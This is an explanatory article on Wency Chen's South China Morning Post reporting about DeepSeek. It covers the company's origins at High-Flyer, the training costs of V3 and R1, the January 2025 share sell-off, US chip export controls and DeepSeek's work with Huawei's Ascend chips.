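# Wency Chen's reporting on DeepSeek for the South China Morning Post

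## The reporter, the newspaper and the company

Wency Chen is a technology reporter at the South China Morning Post (SCMP), Hong Kong's English-language daily. Her coverage of companies includes DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou. DeepSeek builds large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It released a general-purpose model, V3, on 26 December 2024 and a second model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek said V3 cost less than US$6 million to train. US technology shares fell heavily on 27 January 2025. Several SCMP journalists have written about DeepSeek, some of them far more often than Chen.

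### Chen's career and her DeepSeek articles

Chen studied at Columbia Journalism School in New York, where she reported on subjects including art exhibitions, the city's public schools and Asian immigrants. She then covered technology from Beijing for KrASIA, a news site about Asian technology and business, according to her author page on the site, *Wency Chen*. In 2019, she reported that Huawei's smartphone shipments had grown 66% in a quarter. She later wrote about AI voice agents for customer service in Southeast Asia and the attempted US ban on TikTok, which she was still covering when Joe Biden was president-elect. So she had written about AI products and US pressure on Chinese technology firms some years before DeepSeek became known.

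Chen wrote or co-wrote at least two SCMP articles on DeepSeek or its founder, Liang Wenfeng. One is a long feature she wrote with Ben Jiang, Ann Cao and Zhou Xin soon after the market fall of January 2025. *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative* argues that the company's cheap models changed how China sees its place in the AI industry. She wrote the other article, "DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng cleans up on chip firm Moore Threads' Shanghai IPO", alone. Published on 8 December 2025, it covers the profit that a hedge fund co-founded by Liang appeared to have made when the Chinese chip designer sold shares to the public. The South China Morning Post's *Liang Wenfeng* feed lists this article and a January 2026 report by Chen on Ernie 5.0, a model from DeepSeek's competitor Baidu.

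Other outlets reprint or summarise SCMP articles, sometimes without naming the reporter. The Korea Times' *How tech start-up DeepSeek emerged as unlikely game changer* (2025) is an SCMP explainer of 30 January 2025 with no reporter named. *Chinese Startup DeepSeek's AI Model Outperforms Meta and OpenAI*, from the newsletter ARPU, retells an early SCMP report on V3 and also has no named author, so neither piece can be attributed to Chen.

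### Who else covered DeepSeek

Other journalists wrote much of the paper's best-known work on DeepSeek, above all Ben Jiang, a Beijing reporter who also once wrote for KrASIA. He was the sole writer of an article on the company's staff, *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, for which he went through the list of authors on the V3 technical report, looked at career websites and interviewed former employees. Jiang and Bien Perez, who has been at the SCMP since 2000, wrote *Meet DeepSeek*, a widely read introduction to the company from the first days of 2025. Reporters outside the technology desk covered the diplomatic side. In *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war*, Zhuang and Zhang asked experts whether the American policy of containing Chinese technology had failed.

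Coverage of DeepSeek soon grew well beyond what one reporter could write. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek* topic page listed 28 items between 26 March and 25 April 2025, ranging from a South Korean privacy investigation to a Hong Kong cryptocurrency firm's first AI product. Vincent Chow later became the most frequent contributor. Of the articles in the Liang feed from July 2025 to March 2026, eight are by Chow (one with Xinyi Wu), six by Jiang and two by Chen, counting the one on Baidu.

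Chow has continued to cover DeepSeek. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) described the company's move into harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent that can carry out tasks by itself. Coco Feng has mostly written about the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his money. In January 2026 she reported that his hedge fund had returned 56.6% in 2025. In July, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) described a transcript of his private remarks.

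### What a byline shows

A shared byline shows only that the newspaper credits each person named with some part of the work, which may mean interviews, documents, translation or writing. It does not show who wrote a given paragraph, or which of the four would defend the whole argument. The feature's claim about China's changed view of itself therefore belongs to all four people in the byline, and nobody outside the newsroom can say how much of it is Chen's.

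An article with a single byline is better evidence of what that reporter wrote than one with a shared byline, though editors commonly write the headline and may rework the text. A news report also consists largely of information from companies, filings and analysts. In the Moore Threads piece, Chen wrote that Liang "appears to have made a big score". This is a judgement about the evidence for a profit, and it doesn't show whether she thinks well of DeepSeek.

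In August 2025 Zhou Xin, one of Chen's co-authors on the feature, published a signed column in the SCMP's opinion pages suggesting that a number format devised by DeepSeek could help Chinese chips to train powerful models. No comparable opinion piece by Chen on DeepSeek has turned up, so her articles about the company are best read as news reporting rather than as statements of her own views.

### The owner of the newspaper

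Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, owns the SCMP. It also makes Qwen, a family of language models that compete with DeepSeek's. When DeepSeek published test results for a trial version of R1 in late 2024, it claimed to have beaten models including Qwen 2.5 on three of six reasoning tests. The SCMP discloses the tie. In a March 2026 opinion article, Ke Meng noted Alibaba's ownership of the paper when mentioning Qwen.

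This is a reason to check any SCMP comparison between the two companies against another source, but it is not by itself evidence of slant. Evidence of bias would be an article that played down a DeepSeek result or flattered a Qwen one, and the early coverage is, if anything, admiring of DeepSeek. Jiang called V3 a breakthrough. Jiang and Perez opened their piece with Jim Fan, an Nvidia scientist who had named DeepSeek the year's "biggest dark horse" among open models. Chow's SCMP stories from September 2025 were less flattering. They covered how easily users could get round the models' safety limits and the models' tendency to make things up, and they drew on documents that DeepSeek itself had published.

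### Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer and DeepSeek

DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was born in 1985 and is a schoolteacher's son from Zhanjiang in southern China. He entered Zhejiang University in Hangzhou in 2002 and left in 2010 with a bachelor's and a master's degree in information engineering. According to The Korea Times explainer, he became interested while there in using machine learning for quantitative trading, in which computer models choose what to buy and sell.

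In 2015 he founded High-Flyer Quant to do this (Chen and others at the SCMP call him a co-founder). By the end of 2017, AI models ran nearly all of the fund's operations. It managed more than 10 billion yuan (US$1.4 billion) by 2019, and briefly more than 100 billion yuan in 2021.

Success brought trouble with it. Jiang and colleagues begin their feature in 2022, when Liang's trading business faced mounting pressure from regulators. On 28 January of that year High-Flyer publicly denied that firms like it had caused a plunge in Chinese shares. In the same year Liang reportedly gave 138 million yuan to charities under the pseudonym "an ordinary little pig". (The four reporters write "quantum trading" throughout this passage. They mean quantitative trading, which has nothing to do with quantum physics.)

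High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would set up an independent research organisation to explore artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with humanlike intelligence that can do tasks it was not specifically trained for. Liang launched DeepSeek the following month. He told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that he meant to open the results to everyone, so that the technology would not end up with a few people and businesses. He also said, without elaborating, that the company had accumulated more than 10,000 graphics processors from Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI developers use.

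That stockpile and High-Flyer's profits explain how an apparently tiny company could compete. DeepSeek is young enough to be called a start-up, but the term is somewhat misleading given its resources. Its registered capital in January 2025 was only 10 million yuan, and Liang had no short-term plans to raise outside money. Six other Chinese start-ups building language models raised a combined total of at least 20 billion yuan in 2024.

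Liang said that DeepSeek gave most of its core technical roles to fresh graduates or people with a year or two of experience. Jiang counted 150 researchers and engineers on the V3 report, plus 31 people who worked on data. According to Chow, an updated version of the R1 paper suggested that all 18 of R1's core contributors were still with the company in January 2026, while rivals were offering large sums for such people.

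DeepSeek opened its first round of outside funding in April 2026 and closed it in June, according to *DeepSeek发新论文，作者超百人* (2026), by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang led the round himself, which kept him in control. News of a second round followed in July, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money.

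By 19 November DeepSeek had registered the resulting capital increase. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reported in *#DeepSeek 新聞* that 31 partners were joining, including the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek could list on Shanghai's STAR market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, as early as the second quarter of 2027. In the remarks that Feng described in July 2026, Liang still put the long-term goal in AI ahead of short-term gains.

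### Four terms in the coverage

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can try an approach, correct a mistake or start again, while a standard language model begins its answer at once. V3 is a standard model, which the University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025) placed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. R1 is a reasoning model built on V3.

A reasoning model needs more computation during inference, the stage after training when the finished model runs for users, because it writes much more before it answers. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, attributes most of the improvement in R1's trial version to this extra computation. DeepSeek showed users its model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid the reasoning of its model. Visible reasoning lets users follow how the model reached an answer, but it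 may also help people who want to manipulate the model.

**GPU-hours.** A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is the type of chip that does most of the computation in AI. One GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour, the usual unit of training effort. V3 took 2.788 million of them on a cluster of 2,048 chips, according to the technical report that Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* summarises. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1,361 hours for each chip, or 57 days of continuous running. That fits the two months in the SCMP's early articles. To turn the effort into money, DeepSeek assumed a rent of US$2 per GPU-hour:

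2.788 million GPU-hours × US$2 = US$5.576 million

This is where the "US$5.58 million" in the press comes from. It is a calculated rental price for a stated amount of chip time, and the company did not present it as its total spending.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion of them. When a developer publishes them, the model has **open weights**, and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it without the developer's involvement and train it further for another purpose.

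The SCMP, like most newspapers, calls this "open source", which Jiang and Perez define as public access to a program's source code. Someone with only the weights can use and alter a model, but reproducing it would also take the training data and the full training code. DeepSeek also attached conditions to V3. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists military use, harm to minors and the generation of false information among the excluded purposes. The standard definition of open-source software does not allow such limits on use.

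The US government bans the sale of the most advanced chips to China and restricts sales of the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a less powerful chip that complied with the rules, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for V3. The rules apply to new sales, so Chinese companies can keep the chips they bought earlier. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek reportedly had a stock of Nvidia's A100 chips from before the ban, although the company said it had trained its new model on H800s. In July 2024, five months before V3 came out, Liang said that High-Flyer's problem was not money but the American restrictions on chips.

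## V3, R1 and the low-cost claim, December 2024 to early 2025

The general public took little notice of V3 or R1 when DeepSeek released them. Even in China, AI specialists had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who write the newsletter ChinaTalk. R1 came out on 20 January "with little fanfare" (Sun and Zhang, 2025). A week later US technology shares fell, and Chen and three SCMP colleagues wrote their feature to explain what had happened. It is the only article on DeepSeek from these weeks known to carry her name.

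### How DeepSeek built the two models

V3 was cheap to train largely because of its design, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a network containing many small sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few experts, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This design wastes computation if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

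DeepSeek also saved on memory and arithmetic. V3 stores a compressed record of the text it is working on. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* that this record is about 93% smaller than the usual kind. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which need less memory than the more common sixteen-bit ones. The company said it was the first to show that this worked for an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues say leading US labs had been doing it for some time.

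On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, V3 scored 88.5, against 87.2 for GPT-4o and 88.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did worse than both on short factual questions in English. DeepSeek measured these results itself, but The Decoder (2025) reported that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis also found V3 competitive with the most advanced models. Patel and colleagues point out that GPT-4o was by then seven months old, a long time in AI.

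R1 started from V3-Base, which is V3 before its final tuning. DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program rewards a model for good results. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The program checked the final result against a known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave points for correctness and for the required format. It then scored each answer relative to the other 15:

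score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It doesn't require people to write out model solutions or a second neural network to judge the reasoning.

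R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training, some on ordinary writing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results for the finished model that are roughly level with those of OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 65.9 to o1's 63.4 on a set of programming problems and 71.5 to 75.7 on PhD-level science questions, but was far behind on short factual questions, at 30.1 to 47.0. DeepSeek's own table includes several tests on which R1 did not lead, so Patel and colleagues are unfair to accuse the company of leaving them out. They make a better point about Google, which had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 and received none of the attention.

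### The argument of the feature

Jiang and colleagues write that R1 caused the sell-off of 27 January, which wiped nearly US$1 trillion off technology stocks, including US$600 billion off Nvidia. In their account, V3 and R1 "rivalled the performance of OpenAI's offerings at a fraction of the cost", and this cast doubt on the assumptions behind the high valuations of US chip and AI companies. They add that DeepSeek is changing how China sees its own role in the industry. In 2022 High-Flyer, the firm DeepSeek grew out of, had to deny causing a fall in Chinese shares.

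The facts in this passage hold up well, apart from the mistaken use of "quantum" for quantitative trading. "Cost", however, could mean either what customers pay to use a model or what the developer spent on making it. The case for low prices is simple, since R1 matched o1's quality at a price 90% lower, according to Stanford FSI. The case for low development costs rests mainly on the US$5.576 million figure that DeepSeek gave for V3.

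### What the US$5.576 million covers

DeepSeek divided V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours into three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million. Teaching it to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. The company also said that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. These figures are at least consistent with one another, since 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate would take 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, and the later stages bring the total to the 57 days calculated earlier.

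The stated costs cover only the official training of V3. DeepSeek said in the same passage that it had excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes.) The sum also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

The reported cost also omits the training of a model that V3 learned from. During V3's final tuning, DeepSeek trained it on the output of a model in the R1 series, which the company had not yet released. The 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage are far too few to include training such a model, if it needed anything like the computation that R1 did.

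DeepSeek had not yet published a cost figure for R1, but many reports applied the V3 figure to it. Scott Nover, writing for GZERO Media, said that DeepSeek claimed to have needed only US$6 million in computing power for R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had deliberately withheld the R1 figure because it would show that the company had more chips than people believed.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or US$294,000 at the same rent of US$2 per GPU-hour. This counts against the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding a large cost, since 512 chips are a quarter of the cluster that trained V3.

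The US$294,000 covers only the step from V3-Base to R1. A developer starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3-Base, bringing the total to just under US$5.9 million. DeepSeek did not count the work of testing its methods on a smaller model, for which it used A100 chips.

### Comparison with Meta and with the price of the servers

The fairest comparison is with another model's training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, took 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, according to The Decoder. At US$2 an hour, that would cost about US$62 million. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that V3 also beat the Meta model on important tests.

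Much of this gap comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, while V3 uses 37 billion, a ratio that is also about 11 to 1. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same computing power as the Nvidia H100s that Meta used, but exchange data with one another more slowly. DeepSeek's achievement was to make a much sparser network perform as well as a dense one, and to keep the slower connections between chips from offsetting the reduction in computation.

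SemiAnalysis measured something else. Patel and colleagues estimated on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers represented an investment of about US$1.6 billion, with a further US$944 million for operating them. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer for trading, research, training and serving users. They called the US$6 million headline "wrong" and likened it to taking one line in a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. (They also described it as the price of pre-training alone, which is a small mistake. Pre-training accounts for US$5.328 million, and the published total includes the two later stages.)

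| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US$5.576 million (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*) | Rental value of the chip time for V3's official training | Earlier research, experiments, data, staff |
| US$294,000 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Rental value of the chip time for turning V3-Base into R1 | V3-Base itself, trials on a smaller model, staff |
| 30.8 million GPU-hours (The Decoder) | Chip time for training Llama 3.1 405B | Meta's research, staff and other models |
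| US$1.6 billion (Patel and colleagues) | Estimated investment in all servers available to DeepSeek | Operating costs, which they put at US$944 million |

All four can be true at once. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, training V3 occupied about 4% of them for less than two months, and the rest of the fleet's time went to other work. A laboratory needs a large fleet to find out which designs are worth a final training run, so US$1.6 billion is closer to what a competitor would have to spend to build a comparable laboratory, while US$5.576 million is closer to the cost of repeating V3's training once the method is known.

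The SemiAnalysis figure is an outside estimate, and other estimates varied. Experts who spoke to Reuters thought the investment behind V3 might exceed US$1 billion. Stanford FSI put the price of 10,000 A100s at close to US$80 million and that of 50,000 H800s at US$50 million. The second figure is almost certainly an error, because it implies a price of US$1,000 per H800, an eighth of that for the older A100. In the same article, Stanford FSI found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's training figure, but thought the company had reported its costs in a way that made it look as economical as possible.

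DeepSeek used the same rental method to estimate the cost of serving its users. On 1 March 2025 it put the daily cost of running V3 and R1 at US$87,072 and the theoretical daily revenue at US$562,027, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The difference is 545% of the cost. At US$2 an hour, the cost corresponds to about 1,800 H800s running around the clock. A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had supposed that DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win customers, but these figures suggest a healthy margin on each paid query. DeepSeek's actual income must have been much lower because its chatbot was free, and the calculation again leaves out research costs.

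The feature's phrase "a fraction of the cost" is correct when it compares one training run with another, and in Llama's case the fraction was about a tenth. It is misleading when a reader compares US$5.576 million with the capital budgets of US technology companies, some of which had committed to spending US$65 billion or more each in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure.

### The sell-off of 27 January 2025

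Nvidia's shares fell 17% that Monday, cutting the company's value by US$589 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company on record, according to the technology writer Mitch Leslie. Lim (2025) reported in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model* that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, dropped 3%. Power companies' shares also fell, because investors had expected data centres to need a great deal of electricity. Constellation Energy, the largest owner of US nuclear plants, lost 20%.

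Leslie also lists Meta among the losers, but its shares recovered during the session and closed higher, according to Fortune (2025). In a headline two days later, the South China Morning Post listed Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the billionaires hit hard and said that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had escaped unscathed.

The timing of the fall is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and US markets had traded for four days since R1's release without a comparable drop. Attention to DeepSeek grew over the weekend. Its chatbot, which ran on R1, displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to The Irish Times' *The global AI race* (2025). It also led the chart in 51 other countries. Excitement in the industry seemed to peak on the Monday, as news of the US ranking spread, according to the Korea Times explainer. Jiang and colleagues are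 right to name R1 as the catalyst, but the app probably did more than the research paper to bring R1 to investors' notice, and the cost figure that alarmed them was V3's.

Prominent Americans in the industry were mostly complimentary. Jim Fan's "dark horse" remark, quoted by Jiang and Perez, came from a New Year's Day post about V3, almost four weeks before shares in Nvidia, his employer, crashed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price". He was praising the price to customers and did not endorse any figure for the cost of training. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances showed the need for more of its chips. President Donald Trump called the news a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also a positive development, since companies might now get the same results for less money.

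### Whether investors overreacted

An investor who believed that DeepSeek had built a leading AI laboratory for US$6 million was mistaken. In *DeepSeek Proves It*, Zemlin (2025) argued that Wall Street had drawn the wrong lesson and that the real one was the strength of open-source development. He heads the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so this conclusion suited him.

A more general argument is that when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people may find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Kurz and Chang (2025), credit analysts at S&P Global, described how efficient models could in this way lead developers to build more sophisticated ones that need more powerful chips. Patel and colleagues thought people were exaggerating the effect, but already saw DeepSeek's models raising prices for Nvidia's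 H100 and H200 chips. Chinese researchers and investors at a private meeting on 26 January, the day before the crash, also concluded that demand for computing power would remain strong.

Patel and colleagues also argue that V3 continued an existing trend. By common estimates, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a quarter every year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that it could fall to a tenth. This argument is weaker than it looks, because V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, while an 11-fold saving would take about 21 months at the slower rate and a little over a year at the faster one. Llama's design was not especially efficient, which makes V3's saving look larger, but investors still had some reason to think that costs were falling faster than they had assumed.

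There are other grounds for defending the market. A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so a modest change in expectations can move it a lot. If a company with less powerful chips could match OpenAI within months and then publish the weights, US developers might not be able to charge enough to recover their spending, and might order fewer chips. Investors could worry about that without believing the US$6 million headline. Although Kurz and Chang talked of rising demand, they thought future spending would depend on whether internet companies could make money from their models.

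The trading also looks more selective than a panic would. Shares in companies that sell chips and electricity fell, while Meta, which buys many chips and gives its models away, ended the day higher. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, recovering a little under half of the loss. Investors seem to have decided overnight that they had overreacted, but they still took the news seriously.

On balance, the fall was too large for what investors had learned, and little evidence supported the belief that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. Jiang and colleagues did not rely on that belief. They wrote that DeepSeek had cast doubt on the assumptions behind US valuations, which was true whether or not the doubts were justified.

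### China's view of itself

Much of the evidence for the feature's last claim comes from businesspeople. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game Black Myth: Wukong, called DeepSeek an achievement that "shapes our national destiny", according to Schneider and colleagues. Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company Qihoo 360, wrote that the Chinese should be confident of eventually winning the AI contest with America. In February 2025 Liang and the founders of Alibaba and Huawei attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with leaders of private companies. Fortune described a jolt of optimism in a country that had been mostly pessimistic.

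A year later, the start-up founder Wu Chenglin said in The Star's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock* (2026) that DeepSeek "gave a lot of people confidence" that they had lacked. His company, DeepWisdom, had nearly failed three times before DeepSeek's success and raised US$30 million in the year after it. Liang had told an interviewer in July 2024 that Chinese companies lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, rather than capital.

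American alarm helped persuade the Chinese. One of the Chinese headlines that Schneider and colleagues translated celebrated DeepSeek's dominance of the foreign media. Meanwhile, experts abroad were revising their views. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, told Fortune that he and many others had been wrong about China's ability to make such breakthroughs.

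Executives and founders have reasons to sound hopeful in public, and their remarks are weak evidence of what most Chinese people thought. Not everyone in the industry concluded that China was about to overtake the United States. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen project, gave a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would surpass a leading US one within three to five years, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post.

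## Chips and open weights, from 2025 to December 2026

Besides discussing DeepSeek's costs, early coverage claimed that V3 and R1 proved Chinese companies could build excellent AI despite US restrictions on chips, and that DeepSeek had strengthened the whole Chinese industry by publishing its models. Chen's two articles are mainly relevant to the claim about chips. Her SCMP colleagues did most of the reporting on openness and its risks.

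### How DeepSeek worked around its chips

The H800's slow connections to other chips especially hinder a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens to experts on other chips. The V3 technical report describes how DeepSeek designed the model and its software around this weakness. The router sends each token to experts on at most four servers, each with eight chips. The chips exchange data for one batch of text while they calculate for another. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage this traffic. Jiang and Perez quoted Nvidia's Jim Fan, who saw V3 as a case of scarce resources making developers more inventive.

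In January 2026, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post on a paper by DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and researchers at Peking University. The paper proposed a way to make models much larger despite the limited memory of GPUs.

All this is good evidence of engineering skill, but V3 ran on American chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. According to Stanford FSI, Liang started accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, before the US controls began. V3 showed that a good team could build a nearly leading model on hardware that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, but not that Chinese chips would have been good enough or that DeepSeek could keep up as its competitors bought faster chips.

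### What Liang has said about the restrictions

Liang called the restrictions a serious problem in his July 2024 interview, and in January 2025 he reportedly told Premier Li Qiang that export controls were still a bottleneck. He was blunter in a meeting with investors, the minutes of which leaked in July 2026. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

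Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This makes the minutes more likely to be broadly genuine. But Liang was speaking to people whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to present the chip shortage as his only real disadvantage.

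According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Being late explains much of that difference. If, as commonly estimated, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a quarter every year, a company 12 to 18 months behind needs only a quarter to an eighth as much. DeepSeek's own methods would then account for a further 2.5- to 5-fold reduction. At the faster rate that Dario Amodei thought possible, they would account for a twofold reduction at most.

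Zhang also reports that DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 chips that Patel and colleagues thought it could use in January 2025. Their estimate covered chips shared with High-Flyer and included some much weaker ones, which may explain part of the difference. But if the minutes are accurate, the estimate was probably too high.

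### The report of smuggled chips

In December 2025, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, a newer generation that US rules barred from China. Nvidia called the alleged smuggling scheme far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it, but that it pursued any tip it received. DeepSeek is not known to have responded publicly.

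The leaked minutes lend the report some support. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The remark does not specify which chips or how DeepSeek would get them, so it falls well short of confirming The Information's account.

If DeepSeek did use smuggled chips, its later models are weaker evidence of what a company can do under the restrictions. V3 is a separate case because it came out a year before the report and DeepSeek says it used H800s. The restrictions seem to have slowed DeepSeek without preventing it from building strong models.

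### Chen's article on Moore Threads

In December 2025 Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that two High-Flyer entities had subscribed to 82,244 shares of Moore Threads, a GPU designer, at 114.28 yuan each. The price rose more than fivefold on the first day of trading. Ngo (2025), in *Founder of Moore Threads, China’s ‘Nvidia,’ becomes billionaire after blockbuster IPO*, puts the increase at 425%, which gives the gain:

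82,244 shares × 114.28 yuan = 9.4 million yuan paid

9.4 million yuan × 4.25 = about 40 million yuan gained (US$5.6 million)

The gain briefly reached about 47 million yuan at 688 yuan a share, the highest price that Gao and Li report. These are paper profits, and they belong to the funds that bought the shares, so partly to High-Flyer's clients. The headline, in which Liang "cleans up", makes the profit sound more personal than it was.

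High-Flyer's purchase looks like an ordinary investment in a popular share sale, and it does not indicate that DeepSeek uses Moore Threads' processors or has special access to them. High-Flyer received about 0.12% of the 70 million shares Moore Threads sold, or less than 0.02% of the company. Gao and Li mention that other quantitative funds, including Ubiquant and Lingjun, also took part.

High-Flyer also profited in July 2026 from shares in CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng scores 820 mln yuan profit from Changxins surge* reports that funds managed by Liang received 20.2 million shares and made a first-day paper profit about 20 times the one from Moore Threads. DeepSeek itself bought 2.31% of the shares on offer from the robot maker Unitree as a strategic investor and agreed to hold them for 36 months, according to Hedgeweek. A similar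 stake in a chip company would be better evidence of a working relationship than High-Flyer's small allotment in Moore Threads.

No later article by Chen on DeepSeek has come to light.

### Huawei chips for inference and for training

DeepSeek's main partner among Chinese chipmakers is Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI processors. Most of their work together has been on inference, in which a chip answers a question by passing data forward through a finished model. During training, the chip must also work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes more memory and more communication between chips. In pre-training, thousands of chips may have to do this together for weeks.

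On 28 January 2025, the day after the US sell-off, Huawei's leaders decided that its cloud service should quickly offer DeepSeek's models, according to a book cited by Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news agency. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems.

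A partial success followed in June 2026. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that a team had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training comes after pre-training and tunes a model to obey instructions and safety rules. The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's parameters, whereas methods that need less computing power change only a small part of a model or add a small part to it.

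The named partners were Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen. DeepSeek was not among them, and the team would not have needed its help because V4-Pro's weights are open. The news came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, also cites the Shenzhen government, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other. Feng's article does not include how long the work took or test scores for the resulting model.

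Post-training can take a very small share of a model's training compute. V3's took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, less than 0.2%. Turning V3-Base into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total. The Shenzhen project therefore showed that Ascend chips could handle large-scale training calculations, but not that they could sustain a full pre-training run.

Software has been another obstacle, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including the code for its most common calculations and for communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei supplies hardware DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere in sufficient quantity, and DeepSeek in return makes that hardware useful for advanced models. They expect DeepSeek to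 rely primarily on Huawei by 2028, perhaps as early as 2027.

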